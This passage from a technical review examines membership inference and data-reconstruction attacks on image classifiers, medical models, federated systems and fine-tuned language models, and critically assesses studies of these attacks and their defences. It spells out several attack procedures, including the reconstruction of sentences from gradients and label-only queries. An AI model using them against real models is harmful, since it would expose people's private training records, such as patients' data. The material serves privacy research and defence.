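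The attacker can choose candidate records before querying the target model. Long and colleagues tested each chosen record on 100 target models, half of which had trained on it. The cut-off in the table should have produced a false positive rate of about 1%.

| Dataset | Records chosen | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16 of 20,000 | 591 of 800 (74%) | 42 of 800 (5%) | 93% |
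| Census records | 13 of 20,000 | 34 of 650 (5%) | 12 of 650 (2%) | 74% |
| Breast cancer cell samples | 5 of 200 | 8 of 250 (3%) | 1 of 250 (0.4%) | 89% |

The MNIST result is the most convincing. With a much stricter cut-off, the attack still found 24% of members and raised no false alarms in 800 tests. Sixteen images out of 20,000 are far too few to noticeably affect an average. On the other two datasets the attack rarely found members, and the cancer result is based on only nine flags.

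An attacker may not need to query the model with the target record. Long and colleagues searched for other inputs whose confidence scores nearly always rose when the target record was in the training data, then combined the evidence from several of them. This indirect attack identified one census record in about 15% of models, with no false positives, although the direct attack never identified it. A service therefore can't protect a record just by refusing queries that contain it.

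### An audit of individual patients

Long and colleagues selected a few unusual records to attack. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) estimated the exposure of every patient in seven clinical datasets. The AUC in the last column of the table measures how well the basic models made diagnoses or predictions on new data, not how well an attack worked.

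| Dataset | Type of record | Records | Patients | Medical AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 | 0.892 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 | 0.851 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin photographs | 16,523 | Unknown | 0.872 |
| FairVision | Images of the retina | 28,542 | 28,542 | 0.817 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 | 0.936 |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 | 0.916 |
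| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 | 0.815 |

For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so about 100 of them had trained on any given record. To limit overfitting, they penalised large parameters, altered the training images at random and kept the version of each model that did best on unseen data. The models performed within a few percentage points of published ones.

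#### A separate AUC for each record

The attack uses LiRA's rescaled confidence score. For each record, Knolle and colleagues calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this score among the models that had trained on it ("in") and those that had not ("out"). If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, then

AUC for the record = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) ÷ √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. The result is the probability that a model trained on the record gives it a higher score than a model not trained on it. For the three invented patients from the earlier LiRA example, this probability is 0.92 for Maria, 0.53 for the very typical patient and 0.998 for the very unusual one.

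The aggregate AUC compares different records within one model, so it can stay near 0.5 even when the AUCs for a few individual records are near 1. Suppose an attack always determines membership correctly for 1% of records and can only guess about the rest. The aggregate AUC is then 0.51.

Knolle and colleagues warn that the true positive rate at a low false positive rate can also miss such records. If an attack can identify only one member in 10,000, it catches about 0.02% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, while guessing catches 0.01%.

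Many patients had several records, and an attacker who recognises any of a patient's records knows that the patient took part. The audit therefore gives each patient the highest AUC among their records. This inflates the result a little. A patient with 20 records and no real exposure could reach about 0.58 by chance, but not 0.95.

The researchers also kept all of a patient's records together when dividing the data. Dividing the records individually had led them to underestimate the risk for patients with several similar ones. When a patient has nearly identical X-rays, an attacker may not be able to tell which of them the model trained on, but can still tell that it trained on that patient's data.

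#### A few patients at high risk

In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly exposed, although the attack's overall results were close to random guessing. Some patients remained exposed even when the attacker had only part of their record, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs for an emergency patient, or one of the 12 signals in an electrocardiogram.

Knolle and colleagues call an AUC of 0.95 or more near-perfect. At 0.95, if the scores vary equally with and without the patient's record, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% detects the patient's membership half the time. A flag would then raise the chance of membership from 10% to 85%, but from one in 1,000 to only 5%.

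The estimates also assume an attacker with many good reference models.

#### Larger models and sharper images

The number of highly exposed records rose steeply as the researchers trained more powerful models on the skin photographs in Fitzpatrick 17k. The dataset doesn't identify patients, so the audit treats each image as a different person.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Share with an AUC of at least 0.95 | Approximate number of images |
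|---|---|---|---|
| Small residual network (WRN-28-2) | 64 × 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger residual network (WRN-40-4) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| The same transformer design | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 | 1,650 |

Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to model capacity. But the hundredfold jump in the last row came from using the same transformer design on sharper images, so network size can't explain it. The larger models also reused training settings chosen for the small one, which may have controlled overfitting less well in them. The table shows that more powerful models can expose many more people, but it doesn't separate the effects of network size, image detail and overfitting.

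The researchers see the results as support for Feldman's theory and conclude that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. The skin models became more accurate as exposure rose. On CheXpert, exposure also tended to rise with capacity, but the transformers were worse at diagnosis than the residual networks, so at least some of the extra exposure there brought no benefit to patients.

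#### Which patients are most exposed

The audit also examined the 1% of records with the highest AUCs in several datasets. In the emergency department data, records of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were 126% more frequent in this group than expected, so about 2.3% of Medicaid patients' records were among the most exposed 1%. Records of Black patients were 31% more frequent than expected, and those of patients with a cancer diagnosis 18% more frequent.

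The mammogram results were more extreme. Images with findings suspicious of cancer were 1,179% more frequent in the most exposed group than expected, so almost 13% of all such images were in that group. The models had been trained to classify breast density and were not given the tumour findings.

Small groups were generally over-represented, as Feldman's argument suggests, but the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate. Other differences between groups must also matter. In the mammogram data, for instance, breast density probably explains part of the differences between racial groups.

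#### An attack on two public models

Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR. They used RMIA with a single reference model that someone else had already trained on a third dataset, so the attack required no training and no graphics processor. The aggregate AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65.

The test used 25,000 images from each dataset, treating one dataset as members and the other as non-members. CheXpert comes from Stanford Hospital and MIMIC-CXR from a medical centre in Boston. A model may be more confident on X-rays from its own hospital even if it didn't train on them, so the attack's success may partly reflect differences between the hospitals. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that real attackers would face similar differences. Testing the attack on Stanford patients whose images were not in the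 training data would show how much of its success came from the records themselves.

#### What differential privacy and federated training change

Training with differential privacy reduced exposure, and stronger settings reduced it further. But at ε = 1, a strong setting, some patients' AUCs exceeded the maximum that the guarantee allows for a single record. This is consistent with the guarantee, because those patients had contributed several records. Knolle and colleagues recommend applying the limit to each patient's records as a whole.

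They also say that federated learning gives no protection against these attacks, because the attacker needs only the finished model. The audit did not include federated models, though, so we can't tell from it whether averaging clients' updates would have exposed fewer patients. It also did not cover attackers who see updates during training.

### Tabular data in centralised and federated training

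In *SoK*, a review of membership inference on tabular data, Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) tested finished federated models. They ran six attacks, including versions of LiRA and RMIA, on nine datasets covering subjects such as health, income and education. In the federated tests, three participants held equal shares of the data and the attacker was an outside user.

Most attacks did little better than guessing, in both centralised and federated training. Federated training reduced leakage from XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, but also made it much less accurate. On location data, its test accuracy fell from 58.7% to 20.4%, so it may have leaked less simply because it had learned much less. Federated neural networks and logistic regression kept their accuracy better, and attacks on them stayed close to guessing.

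Pêra and colleagues also conclude that overfitting is an unreliable guide to vulnerability. One of their examples is a random forest, another model built from decision trees, which classified 97.9% of its training records correctly but only 52.6% of new ones. LiRA worked badly in this test, with an AUC of 0.507. That doesn't mean the model was safe, because an attacker who answered "member" whenever the model was right would have had an AUC of 0.73.

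Their other example is stronger evidence that a smaller gap between training and test accuracy can accompany greater leakage. On student dropout data, the gap was 12.6 percentage points and the attack's AUC was nearly 0.60, slightly above the 0.56 achievable using only the model's top predictions.

#### Records with a unique combination of values

The study also covered "single-outs", records with a unique combination of a few values an attacker might know, such as age, gender and place of residence. The table gives the lowest and highest share of records that any of the six attacks identified as members.

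| Dataset | Single-outs | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid patients | 330 | 43% | 99.7% |
| Student dropout | 8 | 62.5% | 100% |
| Lifestyle survey | 1,856 | 58% | 100% |

The table does not establish Pêra and colleagues' conclusion that single-outs are highly vulnerable, because all the records tested were members. An attack that always answers "member" would score 100% on them. To show that these records are especially exposed, the researchers would need the false positive rate for similar non-members and the results for ordinary members.

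The results also come only from centrally trained XGBoost models without defences. These models classified almost all of their training records correctly but only 66% to 75% of new ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about models that generalise well or about federated training. In addition, according to Long and colleagues, a unique influence on the model is what makes a record vulnerable, and a record can have a unique combination of age, gender and address without having that influence.

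### Why studies disagree about the gap

Leakage measured with a single threshold for all records tends to follow the generalisation gap closely, as it did in Yeom and colleagues' tests. Both measures compare members with non-members on average. Attacks that give each record its own baseline can find a few highly exposed records, which barely affect the gap.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, compared a confidence threshold with LiRA on CIFAR-10 models whose training data had been altered in different ways. The correlation between the accuracy gap and attack success was 0.708 for the confidence threshold but only 0.221 for LiRA.

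One study compared attack results with memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang had calculated for CIFAR-100 photographs. The more strongly a model had memorised a photograph, the less likely a threshold attack was to identify it as a member, because strongly memorised photographs tend to be unusual and have lower confidence scores. LiRA was most successful on these photographs.

Large differences in the gap went with large differences in leakage, despite the weak correlation for LiRA. In the main CIFAR-10 results, the models trained with altered data had gaps of 6.7 to 7.4 percentage points, which leaves little variation from which to measure a correlation. Li and colleagues also tested four forms of adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to fool it. These models had gaps of 10.6, 11.4, 16.2 and 17.0 points, and LiRA found 10.6%, 12.4%, 17.9% and 23.8% of members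 respectively.

How researchers measure the gap also matters. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* prefers the loss ratio (test loss divided by training loss) to the accuracy gap, based partly on the results in the table. The last column is LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy gap (percentage points) | Loss ratio | Members found |
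|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 6.3 | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, measures against overfitting | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, the same with a pre-trained model | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 27.5 | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, measures against overfitting | 11.5 | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| Shopping histories, standard | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.5% |

On CIFAR-10, measures against overfitting reduced the accuracy gap by only a quarter, but cut the loss ratio by 97% and leakage by almost three-quarters. However, the loss ratio predicts leakage imperfectly across datasets. It was seven times as high for the standard CIFAR-10 model as for the standard CIFAR-100 model, but the CIFAR-100 model leaked more. The shopping model also leaked more than the second CIFAR-10 model, despite having a lower ratio.

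Baluta and colleagues' causal analysis found no single explanation for leakage. They tested 18 proposed causal explanations and rejected seven, and the importance of each cause differed among the six attacks they studied. However, they measured average attack accuracy, so their results give little information about the most exposed records.

A single attack doesn't reliably find those records either. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that the records LiRA flags at very low false positive rates change considerably when the models are retrained, although the ranking of records by likelihood ratio is more stable. A developer who removed only the records flagged in one run could leave other exposed people's records in the training data. Knolle and colleagues reduce this problem by using 200 models, so that each patient's AUC reflects many training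 runs rather than one.

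## Language models trained across clients

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from those before it. Its first layer, the embedding layer, is a table with one row of parameters per token, and training on a text may change only the rows for the tokens it contains. An image classifier, by contrast, uses its whole first layer for every photograph.

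### Reading a client's words

Melis and colleagues used the gradients of the embedding layer to test for membership. For each batch, the attacker lists the words whose rows have a non-zero gradient. A candidate text counts as a member if all of its words are on the list for at least one batch. Melis and colleagues' property inference attacks on text also used this layer.

Suppose a batch contains two reviews, "knee surgery went well" and "long wait". The test flags both, but it also flags "long surgery", which is not in the batch. It does not flag "knee still hurts".

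In the experiment, two participants each held half of the data, and one of them, the attacker, saw the other's gradient after every batch. One model predicted ratings from reviews of health services, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The other predicted people's gender from their check-ins on the app Foursquare, with 30,000 locations as its vocabulary.

| Reviews per batch | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
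|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision for reviews | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| **Check-in histories per batch** | **100** | **200** | **500** | **1,000** | **2,000** |
| Precision for check-in histories | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The test never misses a member, since a member's words must all appear in its own batch. Its only errors are false alarms, which become more common as larger batches lengthen the word list. If half of the tested records were members, a precision of 0.92 means the test wrongly flags about 9% of non-members, and a precision of 0.62 means 61%. The test works from the first batch onwards, so it doesn't depend on overfitting.

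Weight tying makes it harder to tell which words a client used. Many smaller language models, including GPT-2, use the same table to represent input tokens and to predict the next one. A prediction gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, and training adjusts all of these probabilities, so nearly every row of the table changes. The rows for words the client used still tend to change more. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, tested models with and without weight tying. On Pythia-160M, which has separate tables, their method found 866 of the 921 different tokens in the clients' data, with no false positives. On GPT-2, it found 875 of 906, but it had to accept 4,096 candidates to do so, and 79% of them were wrong.

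Adapter training closes this leak because clients freeze the original model, including the embedding table, and train only small added modules. Freezing only the table is not enough to protect the text. *DAGER*, a 2024 attack, lets a server recover whole batches of text exactly from a client's gradients for the self-attention layers, which relate the tokens in a text to one another.

### From words to sentences

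A list of words doesn't give their order. Shrikanth and colleagues showed in November 2026 that a participating client can often recover whole sentences, even though it sees only the average of the other clients' gradients. The attacker follows the protocol and needs a single round:

1. The attacker lists the tokens that the other clients used.
2. The attacker assembles likely sentences from them, guided by the language model and by the gradients of its output layer.
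3. The attacker computes each sentence's own gradients and keeps the sentence if they fit the observed average.
4. The attacker subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences from the average, which exposes fainter traces, and starts again.

In one test, four clients each trained on 32 film review extracts of up to 16 tokens. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 extracts word for word, and seven more passes recovered another 49. The best result was 80.2% of sentences recovered, in tests where the number of tokens in the clients' data was up to four times the model's hidden dimension (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). Earlier attacks recovered no complete sentences under these conditions.

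The texts were mostly very short, and recovery fell towards zero as the clients' data grew much larger. The full attack also requires a network design that Pythia and GPT-J share but most language models don't. In 12 tests on GPT-2, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them exactly right. The paper calls its algorithm federated averaging, but in the main set-up each client sends the gradient from one batch, which is closer to FedSGD. Shrikanth and colleagues report that varying the number of local steps made no difference. The attacker learns that someone trained on a sentence, but not who, unless the sentence identifies them.

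### Pre-training reads most text once

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They pre-train it on a very large, general collection of text, then fine-tune it for a task on a much smaller collection. Federated projects typically start from a public pre-trained model, so the clients' private data enters during fine-tuning.

Membership attacks on pre-training have been weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target, training more than 4,000 models on web text in total. The models in the table each read their training data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently.

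| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

Even LiRA's most confident predictions were unreliable. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 actually were. Half of all the candidates were members, so ranking in the top 1,000 multiplied a text's odds of membership by only about 2.5.

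Training on the same text repeatedly made the models more vulnerable. When a 44-million-parameter model was trained twice on half as much text, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Larger models also leaked more when the amount of text stayed fixed. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, and nobody can afford to train 128 copies of one to run the same test.

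Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for pre-trained models, using attacks that needed much less computation. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so the researchers treated texts from before a model's cut-off date as members and later texts as non-members. But if a text mentions an event after the cut-off, anyone can tell it is a non-member without using the model. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, point out that classifiers with no access to the model scored highly on such tests, while the attacks did little better than guessing when members and non-members came from the same source.

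A difference in topic can mislead in the same way. If the members are mostly legal documents and the non-members mostly sports reports, an attack may only be detecting legal language, much as an attack on chest X-rays may only be detecting which hospital the images came from. Hayes and colleagues avoided both problems by drawing members and non-members at random from one collection.

### Fine-tuning brings overfitting back

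A fine-tuning dataset may have only a few thousand texts, and training often repeats them several times. Unlike in attacks on pre-training, the attacker can also use the public pre-trained model as a reference model, without having to train one, because it shows how the target behaved before it was trained on the private data.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the two models' probabilities for each token of a candidate text. They use only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. As in any classifier, training pushes hardest where the confidence in the correct answer is low, so the model's mistakes are where training on a text leaves the clearest trace. The membership score is

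score = total of the increases in log-probability ÷ total of the decreases

Suppose fine-tuning changed the log-probabilities at four such positions by +1.2, +0.8, +0.4 and −0.4. The score is 2.4 ÷ 0.4 = 6. For a non-member, increases and decreases tend to be more balanced, giving a score nearer 1.

They tested the attack on models fine-tuned on news articles, either by training all their parameters or by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of adapter training. LoRA freezes each chosen parameter matrix and adds to it the product of two narrow matrices. Training changes only these two matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The test used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

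| Model | Fine-tuning | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Full | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 | LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 0.998 | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2-XL | LoRA | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | Full | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2 | LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |

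At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a flag from the attack on the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 multiplies the odds that a candidate was in the training data by about 980. If one candidate in 1,000 were a member, about half of the flags would be correct. Overfitting probably explains much of the attack's success. In a separate test on GPT-2-XL, the attack's AUC rose from 0.895 after one pass over the data to 0.957 after three, as the gap between training and test loss widened.

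LoRA greatly reduced leakage on these articles, but its protection varies with the data. On AG News, another news dataset, the same attack on Llama-2 with LoRA had an AUC of 0.961 and found 46.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Ran and colleagues, who chose their training settings to limit overfitting, measured an AUC of 0.765 for Llama-2 with LoRA on AG News and 0.775 on medical exam questions. The two studies used different attacks and training, so we can't tell how much of the difference on AG News is due to overfitting.

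Another reason LoRA leaks less may be that it learns less. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) found that LoRA reduced leakage from federated models but also lowered their capacity and slowed convergence. Leakage still rose markedly in the largest model tested, which had 13 billion parameters.

Ilić and colleagues trained their models centrally, so their figures don't show how much averaging would help. The attack would work unchanged in federated learning, since any client has both the pre-trained model and the finished global model.

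### Attacks during federated fine-tuning

A server can do better by examining the clients' gradients. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that follows the protocol and sees the gradient from one batch of one client's data. The server needs no reference models or information from earlier rounds.

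Their attack, ProjRes, uses a property of any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of trainable parameters. Each column of that matrix's gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs in the batch:

column = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₚxₚ

The server runs a candidate text through the model to find the input the layer would receive, then checks whether some combination of the gradient's columns reproduces that input. It subtracts the nearest combination from the input, and a remainder, or residual, close to zero indicates that the text is a member.

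For example, suppose a batch gives the layer two inputs, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the gradient's columns are (2, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 0). Adding the columns and dividing by 3 gives (1, 0, 1), so the first input has a residual of zero. For the non-member input (1, 1, 0), the nearest combination of the columns is (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), and the absolute differences add up to 2.

In the main tests, 30 clients trained adapters on batches of 16 texts. The server had to distinguish 100 texts in the current batches from 100 that were not in them. The table gives the AUC.

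| Model | CoLA (short sentences) | Yelp (short tips) | SST (film review sentences) | IMDB (full film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1.000 | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.807 |
| GPT2-Large | 1.000 | 0.880 | 1.000 | 0.819 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.000 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.867 |

FedMIA's AUC in the same tests ranged from 0.49 to 0.75. FedMIA works best when clients train on the same records in every round, but in these tests each update covered only one batch.

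ProjRes works without overfitting. On BERT-Base, its AUC was 1.0 after both one pass and 400 passes over the CoLA data. The number of tokens in the batch limits the attack. Once the tokens outnumber the layer's input dimensions, combinations of the gradient's columns can reproduce almost any input, so the attack also classifies non-members as members. If the tokens outnumber the columns, the gradient can no longer reproduce every member. Long reviews bring the attack closer to these limits, and a client that trained on all its data before sending an update would usually exceed them.

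Deng and colleagues also report success against LoRA, with an AUC of 0.958 on batches of 1,024 sentences. But their LoRA module for Qwen2.5-14B had a rank of 2,560, whereas Ilić and colleagues used 16. With a rank of 16, the gradient of the matrix that receives the input has only 16 columns, and even a small batch contains far more tokens than that. The exact test would then fail, so the result says little about LoRA as people normally use it. (Some figures in the batch-size test also look like copying errors, since the results for batches of 384 and 640 are identical for all five types of module.)

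On BERT-Base, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the gradients reduced the AUC of the ProjRes attack to between 0.52 and 0.58, but also reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 51%. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that ProjRes remains effective under strong differential privacy.

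## Regularisation and other defences without a formal guarantee

Regularisation is any change to training that aims to make a model perform nearly as well on new data as on its training data. Many developers already use it to improve accuracy, so it often takes the least extra work of any defence. Unlike differential privacy, it does not guarantee a limit on what a better attack could reveal. The evidence that it protects privacy comes entirely from attacks that failed or did worse against regularised models.

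### What each method changes

A weight penalty, or weight decay, adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the parameters. A classifier usually needs large parameters to give confidence scores very close to 1, so the penalty tends to reduce the model's extreme confidence on members.

Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at every training step, which makes it harder for a few units to specialise in one record. Spatial dropout, a version for image networks, switches off whole feature maps, each of which shows where one pattern occurs in the picture.

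Early stopping ends training before the model has had many chances to fit individual records. This limits how far members' loss can fall below that of non-members.

Data augmentation randomly alters each record before every training pass, for instance by cropping or flipping a photograph. The model seldom trains on the unaltered record, so it has less opportunity to fit that record's exact details.

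Mixup blends two records and their labels. A picture that is 70% ship and 30% truck gets a target of 0.7 for "ship" and 0.3 for "truck", so training does less to raise the model's confidence on either original picture.

Label smoothing changes only the label. With ten classes, the target might be 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Raising the model's confidence in the correct class above 0.91 would then increase the loss.

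Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, applied most of these methods separately to a small image network trained on CIFAR-100. The table shows the setting of each method that most weakened Yeom and colleagues' loss-threshold attack while costing at most 5% of the original accuracy. The other attack trains a classifier on the confidence scores of known members and non-members. (The figures follow from the relative changes that the paper reports.)

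| Method | Test accuracy | Advantage, loss threshold | Advantage, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Weight penalty | 55.9% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Dropout | 56.5% | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Spatial dropout | 56.2% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Early stopping (after 15 of 30 passes) | 56.7% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Random cropping | 54.8% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Label smoothing | 60.5% | 0.44 | 0.62 |

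Random cropping gave by far the most protection, but only at a strength that reduced accuracy. The amount of cropping that gave the best accuracy lowered the threshold attack's advantage by a quarter, to 0.52. A developer who tunes regularisation for accuracy alone may therefore get much less privacy than stronger regularisation could give.

### When accuracy and leakage rise together

Label smoothing made the network more accurate but also made the trained-classifier attack more effective. At the setting with the highest accuracy, 60.7%, the attack's advantage rose from 0.50 to 0.79. Kaya and colleagues suggest that the model overfits the softened labels and so spreads its confidence more smoothly on members than on non-members. A loss threshold can't detect that pattern, but a classifier that takes all the scores as input can learn it.

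The effect also depends on the data. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li and colleagues used LiRA to attack models that were each trained with random cropping and flipping plus one other method. The table gives the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Added method | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
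|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 8.2% | 70.3% | 34.2% |
| Label smoothing | 92.9% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 39.2% |
| Mixup | 93.0% | 5.2% | 71.2% | 32.7% |
| Masking a random square | 93.1% | 7.7% | 70.3% | 34.7% |
| Random wrong labels | 92.7% | 5.9% | 69.9% | 19.5% |

Label smoothing reduced leakage on CIFAR-10 and increased it on CIFAR-100, although it improved accuracy on both. Giving some records wrong labels at random had the largest effect on CIFAR-100 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. It made the model memorise many unusual photographs less strongly.

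Augmentation can even help an attacker who imitates it. A model trained on shifted and flipped copies of a photograph has fitted those copies too, so the attacker can query it with several of them and combine the outputs. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports that heavy augmentation made such attacks stronger on CIFAR-10 models trained on 2,500 photographs, even though the models generalised better. Li and colleagues found that extra queries strengthened LiRA when they matched the alterations used in training and weakened it when they did not. The attacks Kaya and colleagues tested did not take augmentation into account, so the low figures for random cropping may overstate its protection.

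Combining several methods can do more than using any one alone. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* combined dropout, a heavier weight penalty and five kinds of image alteration. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.1%, and the share of members that standard LiRA found at a false positive rate of 0.001% fell 16-fold, from 4.0% to 0.25%. A version of LiRA that assumes the same spread of scores for every record still found 0.69%, so the reduction was about sixfold when measured by the strongest version in each case.

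Starting from a model pre-trained on ImageNet raised accuracy to 97.0% and lowered the best version's rate to 0.09%. (These figures cover only the records used for fine-tuning, not those used for pre-training.)

Regularisation also made it harder for the attacker to choose a threshold. An attacker who set the threshold using only reference models, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001% on the regularised CIFAR-10 models, got a rate of 0.033% on average. If 1% of candidates were members, an average of about two-thirds of those the attacker flagged as members would be correct, with large differences between target models.

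### Methods aimed at the attack

Adversarial regularisation trains two models together, a classifier and a simulated attacker that tries to recognise the classifier's training records. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the aim as producing representations that resist membership inference. As the attacker improves, the classifier adjusts to reduce

classification loss + λ × attacker's success

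λ sets the weight of privacy relative to accuracy. Training the simulated attacker requires some non-members, and the classifier learns to resist only that kind of attacker. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) did not test this method because earlier work had already circumvented it.

RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling too far. For each batch, it compares the average loss with a target. If the loss is above the target, the model takes an ordinary training step, and otherwise it takes a step that raises the loss. Aerni and colleagues used a target of 0.59, which corresponds to a typical confidence of about 0.55 in the correct answer. But the target applies to the batch average, so a single record can still have a far lower loss than it would if it were left out of training.

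Distillation trains a second model on the first one's confidence scores, usually after softening them. In Kaya and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, it lowered the threshold attack's advantage from 0.69 to 0.22 and the trained-classifier attack's advantage almost to zero, with an accuracy of 54.9%.

However, members still differed from non-members in how much Kaya and colleagues had to alter a photograph before the model became confident about it. On average, members needed 64% less alteration than non-members with strong distillation and 60% less with spatial dropout, even though the threshold attack worked better against spatial dropout. Distillation may therefore partly hide the evidence of membership from existing attacks rather than remove it.

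SELENA, a more elaborate form of distillation, trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. The final model learns each record's answer only from models that did not train on that record, but information can still leak indirectly. Suppose the training data contain two nearly identical photographs of a cat, and the first is wrongly labelled "dog". Models that trained on the first may call the second a dog, and the final model then learns that answer.

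Another method uses only synthetic images for distillation, so the final model is never trained directly on real records. It still learns to match the first model's outputs, which can carry traces of the records that model memorised.

### Hiding or disturbing confidence scores

The operator of a trained model can round its confidence scores or show only the top answer. MemGuard, a defence from 2019, changes the scores to mislead an attacker's classifier. HAMP discourages high confidence during training, then replaces the trained model's scores with random ones ranked in the same order.

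These defences preserve the model's top answer, which is all a label-only attack needs. Training on a record usually makes the answer more stable when someone alters the record slightly, so stability can stand in for confidence. Aerni and colleagues' version of the attack has three steps:

1. The attacker queries the model with 18 versions of a photograph, including flipped and shifted copies.
2. The attacker notes which versions the model classifies correctly.
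3. A classifier trained on the same information from reference models estimates whether the photograph was a member.

For example, suppose reference models trained on a photograph of a ship classify 17 of its 18 versions correctly on average, while those not trained on it average 11. If a target model classifies all 18 correctly, it was probably trained on the photograph. An attacker can infer this without seeing the model's scores.

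Against HAMP on CIFAR-10, LiRA found only 2.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the label-only attack found almost three times as many. Disturbing the scores still gave some protection. On deliberately mislabelled photographs, LiRA with the undisturbed scores found more than twice as many members as the label-only attack. Aerni and colleagues suspect that label-only attacks with more queries could close this gap.

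Defences that change a model's outputs affect only outsiders who can query the model but do not have its parameters. The server already holds clients' updates, so it can run a client's local model itself and read the unaltered scores. A participating client can do the same with the global models.

### Average records and weak attacks

Aerni and colleagues argue that evaluations usually make such defences look better than they are. These evaluations average attack success over a whole dataset, often use attacks that are weak or not adapted to the defence, and compare the defence with differentially private models of much lower accuracy.

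An attack's average success rate can hide a much higher risk to individual records. In an experiment on 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models, LiRA identified about 4% of members across the dataset at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but it detected the membership of the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time.

Training thousands of models for every defence would be impractical, so the researchers used 500 canaries, which are records designed to be about as exposed as the most vulnerable natural records. The canaries were photographs with random wrong labels for most defences, and mislabelled photographs with duplicates for SELENA. The researchers trained 64 models per defence, with each canary in the training data of half of them, and adapted the attack where necessary.

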